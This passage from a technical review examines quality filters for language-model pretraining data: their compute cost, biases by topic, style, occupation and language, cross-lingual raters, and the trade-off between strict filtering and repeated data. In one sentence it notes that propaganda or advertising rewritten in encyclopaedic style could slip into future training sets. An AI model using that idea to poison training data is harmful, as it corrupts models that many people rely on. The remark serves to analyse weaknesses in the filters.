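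A gap of less than one point between two single runs isn't enough reason to choose one scheme over another. The gap is more convincing if it recurs at several model sizes or on different pools. Agreement across tasks also strengthens the evidence. Wettig and colleagues' educational-value model improved on all ten tasks at temperature 2, which would happen by chance once in 1,024 tries if each task were an independent coin toss. One model's scores on different tasks aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, but still stronger than the average alone.

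### What the ratings cost

QuRating used 520 H100 hours to rate 260 billion tokens, or 2 hours per billion, and FineWeb-Edu used 6,000 hours for 15 trillion, or 0.4 hours per billion. However, QuRating produces four ratings in one pass, so its compute time per rating is similar, at 0.5 hours per billion tokens. A developer who wants only the educational value rating still needs the full 2 hours per billion.

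Zhuang and colleagues calculate that the model-based ratings for Meta-rater took 1.4 times as much computation as training their 1.3-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, and 17% as much as training their 3.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

Both figures look far too low. They list 6.2 × 10¹⁹ operations for QuRating's rater, but a rater with 1.3 billion parameters needs about

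2 × 1.3 billion × 627 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹

operations to read all of SlimPajama. That is 26 times their figure, and about seven times the computation for training the smaller model. Measured times agree. At 2 hours per billion tokens, rating SlimPajama would take about 1,250 hours, while Wettig and colleagues needed 200 hours to train a model of the same size on the same number of tokens.

Whether ratings save computation depends on how much developers use them. QuRating's educational rating saved about 100 hours of training per model, so training six such models would save enough computation to make up for producing the ratings. Training a single model of about 7 billion parameters on the same 30 billion tokens would also save enough, if the gain held at that size.

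Rating the pool usually takes little compute compared with training a model meant for actual use. Ben Allal and colleagues trained SmolLM2 on 11 trillion tokens, which took about 10²³ operations. Rating all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb takes about 3% of that, and they could use FineWeb-Edu without doing the rating themselves because Hugging Face had already released it. Once the ratings exist, changing the cut-off takes almost no compute, but changing the criterion takes much more because a new rater has to process the whole pool.

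### Beyond school exams

Educational filters do best on tests that resemble school exams, and these tests make up much of the usual averages. Five of the eight tasks in the Meta-rater paper are school-style questions on science or reading. The two ARC sets account for 72% of the gain from QuRating's educational rating in that paper, and without them the gain falls from 2.4 points to 0.9. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their models only on academic benchmarks, without first training them to follow instructions, and that an evaluation closer to how people use models might be more reliable.

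The best evidence on coding comes from Ben Allal and colleagues, who applied FineWeb-Edu's method to source code, with a separate rater for each of 15 programming languages. They kept files rated 3 or higher, except in Java, where a cut-off of 2 worked better. To test the filter, they continued training a partly trained SmolLM2 on 200 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered code. The Python scores below come from HumanEval, and the rest come from MultiPL-E, which has similar problems in other languages.

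| Language | Tokens before filtering | Tokens kept | Score, unfiltered | Score, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 50.6 billion | 21.8 billion | 20.7 | 25.6 |
| C++ | 69.7 billion | 16.0 billion | 16.7 | 24.8 |
| JavaScript | 45.3 billion | 11.1 billion | 18.2 | 22.4 |
| Java | 45.6 billion | 42.1 billion | 17.6 | 22.7 |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a gain of 5 points in one language could be chance, but gains of 4 to 8 points in all four languages are more convincing. Strangely, removing 8% of the Java text helped as much as removing 57% of the Python text. Either the worst Java files do a lot of harm or part of the gain is noise. The tests are all short, self-contained exercises, so they don't show whether the filter helps a model work on a large program.

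For mathematics, Ben Allal and colleagues wrote a prompt that gives higher scores to text with reasoning at middle-school and high-school level. They used the resulting rater to score InfiMM-WebMath, a collection of 40 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Training on the 8.5 billion tokens that scored 4 or 5 gave better results than training on the whole collection. InfiMM-WebMath had already been filtered with a similar method but a different prompt, so the wording of the criterion seems to matter here.

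There is less evidence about models after post-training, the later stages that turn them into assistants. In Wettig and colleagues' test, the educational-value model had a 57.3% win rate over 1,000 instructions. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so the preference is clear for that pair of models. The Ask-LLM team also found better question answering after instruction training. Both results come from small models with a short extra stage of training, so they don't show how much of the advantage would remain after the far longer post-training of a commercial chatbot.

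These experiments reveal little about long text. The models in the QuRating, Meta-rater and FIRE papers had context windows of only 1,024 tokens, and those in the FineWeb and SmolLM2 comparisons had 2,048. Because QuRating averages the ratings of short excerpts, its scores can't measure whether a long document develops an argument or repeats itself. Tencent's experiment with whole synthetic books tested ways of arranging text rather than ways of choosing between long documents.

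## What the filters favour besides quality: topics, style, people and languages

A filter that keeps a tenth of the web also changes which topics the remaining text covers. Penedo and colleagues measured this for FineWeb-Edu by sampling 50,000 pages each from FineWeb and the filtered dataset, clustering them by meaning and having a language model name the 100 densest clusters. After filtering, pages about education, learning and teaching made up a much larger share, as did pages about history, culture and politics. Pages about business, finance and law made up a smaller share, as did pages about film and theatre and pages about travel and real estate.

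Much of this follows from the prompt, since schools teach history but not real estate. But a page can also score well just for being about schools, as some did with QuRating. Wettig and colleagues thought a better prompt or a stronger judge than GPT-3.5 might solve the problem. FineWeb-Edu used a newer judge, but its rater gave 4.17 out of 5 to a page advertising a classroom worksheet on binary code. The page tells teachers when to use the worksheet and who drew the pictures, but doesn't explain binary code.

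The topic shift also affects which texts the models predict well. Penedo and colleagues compared their FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many sources. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on research papers, Wikipedia and program code, while the FineWeb model did better on ordinary web text, Reddit, the message board 4chan and tweets in African American English. Few developers would mind doing worse on 4chan, but many people who write in African American English will use the finished models. Penedo and colleagues deliberately didn't remove Paloma's texts from the training data, so some of the gaps may reflect which dataset contains more of Paloma's pages.

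Among words that appear together in FineWeb, the most skewed associations link religion with dating, in phrases such as "christian dating" and "jewish singles". FineWeb-Edu has fewer of these and more associations that suit history and health lessons, such as "man" with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy". The filter seems to have replaced one set of stereotypes with another.

### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

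*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, from May 2026, tests whether raters respond to style by changing the style of pages while keeping their content. Two researchers in Warsaw had Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles. They told the model to keep every fact, add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each page with three raters, FineWeb-Edu's own and the two that Nvidia trained for Nemotron-CC.

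| Rater | Mean rating, original | Mean rating, rewritten | Rewritten pages that newly reach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia, trained on Mixtral's scores | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nvidia, trained on Nemotron's scores | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column comes from the body of the paper, but the abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu. Either figure is large compared with the roughly 7.5% of held-out pages that FineWeb-Edu's rater kept in Hugging Face's test. If few previously accepted pages were rejected after rewriting, then rewriting the whole pool would increase the number of accepted pages by at least 70% without adding new information.

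One of the published examples is a review of a cup of tea, which originally rated 0.52. The rewritten version has a heading and calls the reviewer "the user", but it is still a tea review, and it rated 2.76. That rounds to 3, so the page would have entered the dataset. A blog post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, still too low to pass.

Some increase is reasonable when a page becomes better organised, because the FineWeb-Edu prompt gives credit for coherence and clear writing. The rewriting model also didn't always follow its instructions. It ended the worksheet advertisement with a new sentence recommending the worksheet to educators, though the rating hardly changed (4.15, down from 4.17). But neither explanation accounts for the tea review's increase, because the prompt's third point requires key concepts from school curricula.

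The researchers also sorted FineWeb into 26 subjects, sampled 20,000 pages from each and repeated the experiment with FineWeb-Edu's rater. Rewriting raised the average rating in every subject. For books and literature, about three-quarters of the rewritten pages scored above or close to the median of the originals. The original pages' ratings also differed widely between subjects, with science among the highest, so a cut-off of 3 or 4 over-represents some subjects regardless of style.

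The raters may have learned this preference from their annotators. The 100 pages that people scored lower than Llama, by an average of 0.77 points, came from this experiment. The researchers picked them from the pages whose ratings changed most after rewriting, so the gap was measured on pages where raters are unusually sensitive to style, not on typical web pages.

Reference-based classifiers have a similar weakness. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that such a classifier measures something close to similarity in style or subject. They recommend using it to remove bad text on a large scale rather than to pick out a tiny "golden" subset. A preference for encyclopaedic prose does less harm when the classifier is used this way, because a fluent but chatty page only needs to score higher than spam to be kept.

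It also makes the filters easy to manipulate. Someone who wants to get propaganda or advertising into future training sets can have a language model rewrite each page as an encyclopaedia article with a single prompt.

### Whose pages remain

*AboutMe* (2024) used the pages on which website owners describe themselves to find out whose sites the older filters keep. Filters trained on different reference texts associated quality with particular topics, such as news and media, and so favoured people whose work involves those topics. Similarly, the GPT-3-style filter gave higher scores to school newspapers from wealthier areas.

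Wettig and colleagues tested QuRating on the same collection of 10 million pages, labelled by topic, region and the owner's social role (usually an occupation). They selected 10% of the pages on each criterion and calculated how much of each group remained. A selection that ignored who wrote a page would keep about 10% of every group. These are some of the most and least favoured roles.

| Criterion | Role | Kept at temperature 2 | Kept with top-k selection |
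|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Celebrant (someone who conducts ceremonies) | 16% | 49% |
| Writing style | YouTuber | 8% | 4% |
| Facts and trivia | Postdoctoral fellow | 19% | 51% |
| Facts and trivia | Manicurist | 6% | 1% |
| Educational value | Classroom teacher | 17% | 45% |
| Educational value | Band | 6% | 1% |
| Required expertise | Postdoctoral fellow | 22% | 66% |
| Required expertise | Florist | 7% | 1% |

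A teacher's page is nearly three times as likely to remain as a band's with sampling at temperature 2, and about 45 times as likely with top-k selection. Both methods use the same ratings, so the selection rule alone turns a moderate preference for teachers' pages into near-exclusion of bands' pages. Wettig and colleagues found that QuRating at temperature 2 was slightly more balanced than the filters in the *AboutMe* study.

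Most of these preferences match the criterion, since a postdoctoral fellow's page probably takes more expertise to read than a florist's. But selecting for facts or expertise also removed more pages by people in conventionally female roles, such as manicurist, beauty therapist, quilter and "mommy", although no criterion mentions gender. The rater may be responding to the fact that such pages are often small-business advertising or family blogs. These pages also contain practical knowledge about hair, flowers or toddlers that research pages don't.

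Differences between regions were smaller. At temperature 2, selecting for writing style kept 12% of pages from Southern and Western Europe and 8% from Southern and Eastern Asia. Top-k selection widened the gap, keeping 20% from Southern Europe and 5% from Southern Asia. Selection doesn't always favour rich countries, though. Top-k selection for expertise kept 20% of pages from Central Asia and only 9% from North America. One possible reason is that universities and engineering firms in Kazakhstan publish websites in English, but florists there rarely do.

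Nobody has shown how much these skews change the finished model. A model trained on few pages by hairdressers might answer questions about hair badly, but the usual benchmarks don't include such questions. Wettig and colleagues recommend selecting some topics and languages by hand as well.

### Languages

Wettig and colleagues took QuRating's preference for English Wikipedia articles as a sign that better methods are needed to remove bias from model judgments. The rater's training data may be part of the cause, because the only Wikipedia articles that GPT-3.5 judged were in English, so the rater had to extrapolate to other languages. The preference isn't absolute, since a Spanish guide to handling text in the programming language Ruby rated near the top of the GitHub files for educational value.

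Developers could train a separate classifier for each of the other languages they want to filter, but many languages lack enough good examples. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier can work in a language it was never trained on. They used embeddings from a multilingual model, which places texts with similar meanings close together whatever their language. They trained classifiers on several groups of languages, ran them on French web pages and compared the rankings with those of a classifier trained on French. They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of the selected French text.

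| Classifier trained on | Rank correlation with the French classifier | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 40.9 |
| Six Romance languages, including French | 0.89 | – |
| Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic | 0.88 | 41.5 |
| Five Romance languages, without French | 0.71 | 40.6 |
| No classifier | – | 39.5 |

The Nordic classifier ranked French pages almost exactly as the French one did, and its model scored 0.6 points higher. That lead means little, since changing only the random seed for the classifier's training sample shifted French results by 0.8. Still, the Nordic classifier seems as useful for French as one trained on French.

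What carries over between languages is less clear. It could be something like coherence or density of information, but Turki and colleagues warn that it could also be Wikipedia formatting or the templates of chatbot training data, which look alike in every language. Their comparison gives some support to the formatting and template explanation. The Nordic and French classifiers were trained on the same collection of reference datasets. The Romance classifier without French was trained on a larger collection that added chatbot conversations and Wikipedia-based text, and it agreed with the French classifier much less than the Nordic one did. Turki and colleagues suggest that it had learned Spanish and Italian grammar that doesn't suit French, but the different reference texts could explain the lower agreement just as well.

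As in English, filtering lowered the French score on HellaSwag, from 48.8% without a filter to 47.5% with the French classifier and 46.7% with the Nordic one, while both classifiers raised scores on tests of academic and regional knowledge.

Sabolčec and colleagues transferred the English filters more directly. They translated about 5 million web pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters, and trained a multilingual rater to predict those scores from the original pages. Such a rater might favour pages about English-speaking countries, so they trained small models in Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese and tested them on exam questions from regions where those languages are spoken. Models trained on pages chosen by the FineWeb-Edu version of the rater averaged 36.0%, compared with 35.3% for models trained on pages chosen by a classifier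 that had learned from reference texts in many languages.

Sabolčec and colleagues also tested 8-billion-parameter models on CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs around the world. Models trained on the two selections scored 61.6% and 61.4%, while one that used a version of the rater trained only on English pages scored 59.3%. These tests showed no sign of added bias, but the CulturalBench test could hardly have detected much, because the models had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens of the same text and only the last 63 billion differed. The researchers also limit their conclusion to the translation step and make it conditional on the English filter being unbiased. If FineWeb-Edu's rater gives higher scores to Wikipedia's style in English, the multilingual version will probably do the same in Basque.

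Another of their tests can't detect that problem. They checked whether the rater scores synthetic encyclopaedia-style text higher than ordinary web pages, including in languages missing from its training data. The rater does, but so would one that responded only to encyclopaedic style.

The scores don't transfer well between languages. Sabolčec and colleagues found that the rater gave lower scores in languages it hadn't been trained on, although it still ranked good text above bad. The Nordic classifier likewise gave nine-tenths of French pages a score below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single cut-off for all languages would therefore discard most of the text in some of them. Both teams avoid this by ranking pages within each language and keeping a fixed share. The best share varies by language. With a multilingual classifier, keeping 15% of French pages instead of 10% raised the average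 from 40.6 to 42.1, while the best share for Arabic was 56%.

Translation can also make poor text look good. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how Nvidia translated web pages from nine languages into English to help train an open model of the same name, keeping the pages that the Nemotron-CC classifiers rated high or medium-high. After training had begun, Nvidia noticed that some uninformative pages, such as advertisements and everyday conversations, had received high scores. For the public version of the dataset, it had a language model check the text again, which removed about 10.6% of the tokens and slightly improved benchmark results.

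Nvidia doesn't explain the high scores. A likely reason is that a language model turns clumsy advertising copy into smooth, well-punctuated English, as the Wikipedia-style rewriting did with the tea review. The same smoothing could have inflated some of the scores that Sabolčec and colleagues used to train their rater, but they told the translation model to preserve the original style and even its errors, which should have reduced the effect.

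### Can several criteria correct the skew?

Separate ratings can help a developer find the cause of a skew. Selecting for writing style at temperature 2 kept 16% of wedding planners' pages, while top-k selection for required expertise kept almost none. A developer with both ratings can see which criterion removed the pages and give it less weight, rather than seeing only that they had disappeared, as with a single quality score. Recording advertising separately from educational value, as propella-1 does, could also catch a translated advertisement that reads like a textbook.

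Topic skew is the easiest kind to correct, because a developer can rank each page only against others on the same subject. If a pool contains 1,000 science pages and 1,000 travel pages, a fixed cut-off might keep 300 science pages and 20 travel pages. Keeping the highest-scoring 16% of each subject would give 160 of each, the same total. However, 140 science pages would be replaced by travel pages that the rater scored lower, which may reduce results on science benchmarks. QuaDMix applies a more flexible version of this idea by using separate weights for each subject.

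A preference for a certain style is harder to remove, because it applies within every subject and several criteria may share it. GPT-3.5's judgments on QuRating's four criteria are all positively correlated, mostly at 0.45 to 0.55. At temperature 2, all four selections kept only 7% of pages from online shops. That may be right for shops, but a developer who merges the four selections won't get those pages back. If polished prose also raises ratings on criteria other than writing style, the four ratings will partly repeat one preference.

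Using different annotators doesn't guarantee independence either. The three raters in the Wikipedia-style experiment were trained on annotations from Llama 3, Mixtral and Nemotron, and all three rated the rewritten pages higher. They also share an embedding model, so the preference may come from how they represent text rather than from the annotators. Nemotron-CC's rule of taking the highest of three ranks makes the problem worse, since a page needs a high rank from only one classifier.

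Turki and colleagues tried to stop reference-based classifiers from relying on fluency alone by using fluent but uninformative pages as negative examples, instead of random web pages. These were the pages that a first classifier had ranked between the median and the top quarter. The average score rose from 40.9 to 41.7 in French, no more than the variation between seeds, and from 38.6 to 38.9 in Spanish.

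Developers using written criteria could do something similar by showing the annotator each page in two styles and training the rater to give both versions the same score for reasoning or factual content. The rewritten pages would also be a good test of whether the criteria in a multi-criterion rating measure different things. If they do, rewriting a tea review as an encyclopaedia article should raise its rating for writing style without changing its rating for reasoning.

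## How much to discard: strict filters, repeated data and large training budgets

Most of the experiments so far had more text than they needed, so even a strict filter left enough for a single pass. A long training run may use up the filtered text and have to repeat it. If a developer keeps 10% of a 15-trillion-token pool, a 15-trillion-token run has to go through the remaining 1.5 trillion tokens ten times.

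The pool may also hold less distinct text than its size suggests. *InfoLaw* (2026) collected 15 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl and had only 3.7 trillion left after removing near-copies across all snapshots. The table shows how often a 15-trillion-token run would repeat its text in each case.

| Share of the pool kept | Passes if all 15 trillion tokens are distinct | Passes if only 3.7 trillion are distinct |
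|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 10% | 10 | 41 |

### Ten passes over good text or one over ordinary text

Repeated text gradually loses its value. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that a model can train on the same text about four times before the repeats become clearly less useful than fresh text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better text can make up for that loss. The study compared DCLM-Baseline with the pool that DCLM's classifier filtered to produce it, a reproduction of RefinedWeb about ten times larger. One model made ten passes over a sample of the filtered text, and the other made one pass over the same total number of unfiltered tokens.

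Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens. The table shows how models trained on the filtered text scored on DCLM's 22 tasks. The columns differ in weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and makes the text harder to memorise.

| Passes over the filtered text | Default weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
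| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With the default weight decay, ten passes scored 6.1 points lower than one. Doubling the weight decay narrowed the gap to 2.7 points, and ten passes over the filtered text then beat one pass over RefinedWeb. This lead held at several compute budgets and was larger on MMLU. A developer who tests heavy repetition without retuning the weight decay could therefore wrongly conclude that the filter is too strict.

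However, when Fang and colleagues kept the model and token budget fixed but reduced the amount of distinct filtered text, so that it was repeated more often, the filtered set eventually did worse than a single pass over RefinedWeb. Larger models trained on the same number of tokens reached this point after fewer repeats, while smaller models trained on many tokens per parameter tolerated more.

The comparison also depends on RefinedWeb having enough text for the whole run without repetition. Ten times the compute would mean either a hundred passes over the filtered text or ten over RefinedWeb. Fang and colleagues expect the looser filter to work better when text is much scarcer than compute.

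### A German test with less text to spare

Scarcity is a more immediate problem outside English. *Repetition over Diversity* studied it using the 496 million German pages of FineWeb2. The researchers rated the pages on coherence, information value and educational quality, and also selected the pages that passed all three filters. They then trained 350-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from each selection.

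| Selection | Distinct tokens | Passes | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 100 billion | 1 | 34.4 |
| Coherence | 100 billion | 1 | 36.5 |
| Information value | 65 billion | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| Educational quality | 33 billion | 3.0 | 38.6 |
| All three | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2 |

Scores rise as the selections get smaller, even though the data is repeated more. With 1 billion parameters, the model trained on the strictest selection scored 5.1 points higher than the one trained on random pages. Doubling the training on the strictest selection to 200 billion tokens, or 7.2 passes through the data, added another 0.9 points for the small model and 2.1 for the large one. A small model trained on 200 billion tokens of random pages, with no repetition, still scored well below the small model trained on the strictest selection. After instruction training, three judge models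 marked 11% of the random-page model's answers correct, compared with 20% for the model trained on the strictest selection.

Repeating the data did not make up for a poor selection. The researchers also tested a 21-billion-token set that another German team had chosen with different filters. A model trained on 4.8 passes over that set scored 33.1, lower than one trained on random pages.

This study is also a small test of combining criteria. Requiring pages to meet all three criteria improved scores by only 0.6 points over filtering for educational quality alone, and about 60% of that gain came from OpenBookQA, which has 495 questions and a standard error of about 2 points. The other two filters removed little because 81% of the educational pages also passed them.

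Each selection had its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and this slightly favoured the strict selections. Training on 100 billion tokens covered about 13% more words of the strictest selection than of random pages. That difference is too small to explain a lead of nearly 5 points, since doubling the training added less than one point.

In a second German project, stricter filtering stopped helping at a lower cut-off. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, trained models with 2.7 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each, using a German version of FineWeb-Edu's scale. Keeping only text rated 2 or higher worked better than no educational filter, but raising the cut-off to 3 brought no further gain, so they chose 2. Their pool had nearly a trillion words before this filter, so repetition is unlikely to explain the plateau. They used a different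 annotator from the Berlin team, so the two teams' cut-offs aren't directly comparable.

### When no filter wins

All these runs had a fixed token budget. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026), Mohri and colleagues removed that limit and looked for the lowest loss a model of any size could reach on each dataset with any amount of training.

They couldn't train on the whole 240-trillion-token DCLM pool, so they drew random samples of between 670 million and 10 billion tokens, and trained models with between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. On the smallest sample they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions:

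- A rule requiring at least two common English words, such as "the" or "and", kept 50.4% of tokens.
- A rule against internal repetition kept 45.3%.
- An English-language filter kept 28.2%.
- RefinedWeb's full set of rules kept 13%.
- DCLM-Baseline's full pipeline kept 2.1%.

For models with 15 million parameters, the first four of the five filtered sets gave a lower loss than the unfiltered sample, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample gave a lower loss than all five after enough training. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on unfiltered text.

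The test loss is an average over C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, which are all fairly clean English, so junk in the test data alone doesn't explain why the unfiltered text did better. The comparison used only about 14 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, which is very little for a large model, so Mohri and colleagues repeated it with 100 million. The unfiltered text still did better.

The amount of training needed grows faster than the sample. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample to beat filtering with RefinedWeb's rules, three passes over the 2-billion-token sample and ten over the 10-billion-token sample. A sample 15 times as large therefore required about 150 times as much training. A model with 80 million parameters never matched RefinedWeb's filtering on the largest sample.

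### Why bad text might do so little harm

Mohri and colleagues also added junk to the sample. In one experiment, they added web pages with their words shuffled. Small models got worse, but models with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when shuffled text outnumbered real text eight to one. In that case, the model was still improving when training ended. A shuffled page about France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn that they are related. Pages of random letters taught the models little, but they also did less harm as the models grew.

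The proposed explanation is that a small model has limited capacity and must use the same parameters for good and bad text, so learning one interferes with learning the other. A large model can learn both separately, as long as it can distinguish them from the context.

False statements in ordinary prose are a more serious problem, because nothing marks them as different. Mohri and colleagues analysed this case with a simple model that answers a question according to the share of relevant training text that supports each answer. Let *P* be the share that supports the right answer, *t* the fraction of that text a filter keeps, and *f* the fraction of the wrong text it keeps. Filtering then reduces the loss on the question by

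−ln( *P* + (1 − *P*) · *f*/*t* )

The filter helps only if *f* is smaller than *t*. In a search of the crawl for medical genetics questions, GPT-5 mini judged that an average of 2.80 documents per question supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it, so *P* is about 0.92. A filter that keeps wrong text half as often as right text would lower the loss by 0.04, while one that keeps it twice as often would raise the loss by 0.08. Even a perfect filter could lower the loss by only 0.08. The search covered just four subjects with distinctive keywords, and false claims may be more common on subjects such as diets or politics.

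### How far away is the crossing point?

From these runs, Mohri and colleagues projected how much training compute the full 240-trillion-token pool would need to beat the part that passes RefinedWeb's rules. They made one projection with 600 training tokens per parameter and another with four passes over the pool. Both projections gave about 10³⁰ operations.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a higher New York Times estimate of nearly 10²⁷ for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The crossing point would need about a thousand times as much compute. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a rate at which a thousandfold increase would take a little over four years.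 Mohri and colleagues cite a slower forecast, in which runs reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030.

The projected runs look strange by current standards. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ operations would therefore correspond to a model with 17 trillion parameters trained on 10 quadrillion tokens, or 42 passes over the pool. With only four passes, using the same number of operations would require about 170 trillion parameters. The projected pool is also 24,000 times larger than the largest one tested, so a small error in the fitted trend could move the crossing point a long way.

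Even if the projection is right, it is weak evidence about the rating schemes in use. It concerns RefinedWeb's rules, which don't rate teaching value or reasoning. More than 70% of the sampled tokens failed the English filter, so part of the unfiltered pool's advantage may come from good text in other languages. Nobody has run the same test on a single-language pool, and none of the five filters was a multi-criterion scheme.

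The results also rest mainly on loss, which QuRating's experiments showed to be a doubtful guide when the training data changes. Mohri and colleagues did test on PIQA, ARC-Easy and Social IQA, where the trends were roughly the same but much noisier.

Their finding is compatible with that of Fang and colleagues. Ten passes over filtered text can be the best use of a limited training budget, while a model that can train for longer can learn more from the unfiltered pool. Current developers are much closer to the limited-budget case. RefinedWeb's rules would leave about 31 trillion of the pool's 240 trillion tokens before deduplication, which is more than many large models train on.

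### Looser filters for larger runs

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more practical evidence, because the company had to choose a filter for a real model. It trained Beam, which has 501 billion parameters (23 billion of them active per token), on 23.8 trillion tokens.

Reflection AI rated its English web text, divided it into 20 equal tiers and trained models of increasing size on the top few. Keeping three tiers (15% of the text) worked best at the smallest scale, and keeping six (30%) worked best at the largest scales tested. For its final run, which was far larger still, Reflection AI extrapolated and kept nine (45%). The trend it measured, at budgets far below 10³⁰ operations, is in the direction Mohri and colleagues would predict.

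A small model trained on 20 billion tokens never runs out of good text, so small experiments overstate how well strict filters will work in a long training run. In its tests, Reflection AI therefore shrank the available text along with the token budget, so that each small model repeated its text as often as the final one would. Few of the comparisons between rating schemes did this. *InfoLaw* found that the usual formulas for predicting loss from compute work for fresh text but not for repeated text of mixed quality, so they don't solve the problem either.

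### Repeating better text more often

As in QuaDMix, a developer can also let the best pages enter the training set several times and weaker ones only occasionally.

Fang and colleagues tested this by changing the number of copies of each document. When they chose 138 billion tokens from all 3.8 trillion in DCLM-Baseline, extra copies did not help. Using the best documents once scored 46.1 on the 22 tasks, and using up to four copies of them scored 46.0. They then started with only 280 billion tokens, many of them duplicates. Using up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of the rest scored 41.2, compared with 40.4 for repeating documents equally. The difference is small given that each score comes from a single run, but it makes sense that matching the number of copies to quality matters more when good text is scarce.

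The Olmo 3 team used a gradual rule for a full-scale model. It works separately within each of 24 topics.

1. Rank the topic's web pages by quality and divide them into 20 equal groups.
2. Discard the lowest 40%.
3. Give the remaining groups a number of copies that rises with quality, up to a maximum of seven.
4. Adjust the curve until the topic supplies the number of tokens it should have in the final mixture.

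If *x* is a page's rank within its topic, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the curve in *Olmo 3* is

copies(*x*) = *C* (*x* − 0.4)^*p* · e^(λ(*x* − 0.4)) for *x* ≥ 0.4, and 0 otherwise

A search finds values of *C*, *p* and λ that meet the conditions. Suppose a topic has 100 billion tokens and should supply 150 billion, so its text must appear 1.5 times on average. With *p* = 1 and λ = 0, *C* is 8.3. The top 5% then appears 4.8 times on average, and text between the 70th and 75th percentiles appears 2.7 times. Text just above the cut-off appears 0.2 times on average, so about a fifth of it is included.

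To test the rule, the team trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. For the flat filters, they repeated the selected text as many times as it would be repeated in a run of 4.51 trillion tokens. The results are in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Selection | Passes | Question answering | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.1 | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Top 30% | 1.8 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
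| Top 10% | 5.6 | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Top 5% | 11.1 | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Olmo 3's curve | Varies | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

The curve easily beats every flat filter in all three columns, but probably not through repetition alone. In a second set of runs, the curve alone scored 1.022, 0.821 and 0.809, and adding the chosen topic proportions improved these scores to 0.993, 0.758 and 0.783. If the two sets of runs are comparable, the curve alone still beats every flat filter, but by a much smaller margin than in the table.

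Reflection AI found a similar benefit with a gentler curve. It capped repetition at about two copies, with an average of 1.5, and training was about 10% more compute-efficient than when it sampled the same nine tiers equally. The company treats differences below 5% as noise, so this gain is probably real.

### Saving the best text for last

Developers can also use the highest-rated text near the end of training, when the learning rate is falling. About 22 billion of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's second training stage came from the top 10% of its web pages. The rest was mostly mathematics, code, questions and other specialised text. The team included the web pages mainly to keep the second stage from differing too much from the first, so the model's improvement in that stage isn't evidence for saving the best web text for the end.

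Direct tests have found little or no advantage in saving the best text for the end. Fang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 80% RefinedWeb and 20% DCLM-Baseline. The average score was 41.6 whether they mixed the two throughout or saved DCLM-Baseline for the end. With a 90–10 split, saving it scored 41.0 and mixing scored 41.3. The German researchers tried 50 billion tokens of random pages followed by 50 billion from their strictest selection. This scored 37.6, compared with 39.2 when they used the strict selection throughout, though that comparison changes the amount of good text as well as its order. QuRating's curriculum experiments gave only small gains.

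Using data late in training still has practical advantages. A developer can add text that wasn't ready when training began, or give a small specialised collection more influence without repeating it for months.

### What graded ratings make possible

A yes-or-no filter fixes the amount of text in advance. If a run needs twice as much, the developer can only repeat what passed or build another filter. With graded ratings, the developer can rate the pool once, then take the top 15% for a small model or the top 45% for a large one, repeat the best pages, and make a separate selection for late training. DCLM's classifier and FineWeb-Edu's rater both produce such grades, but anyone who downloads only the filtered datasets does not get the pages below the cut-off.

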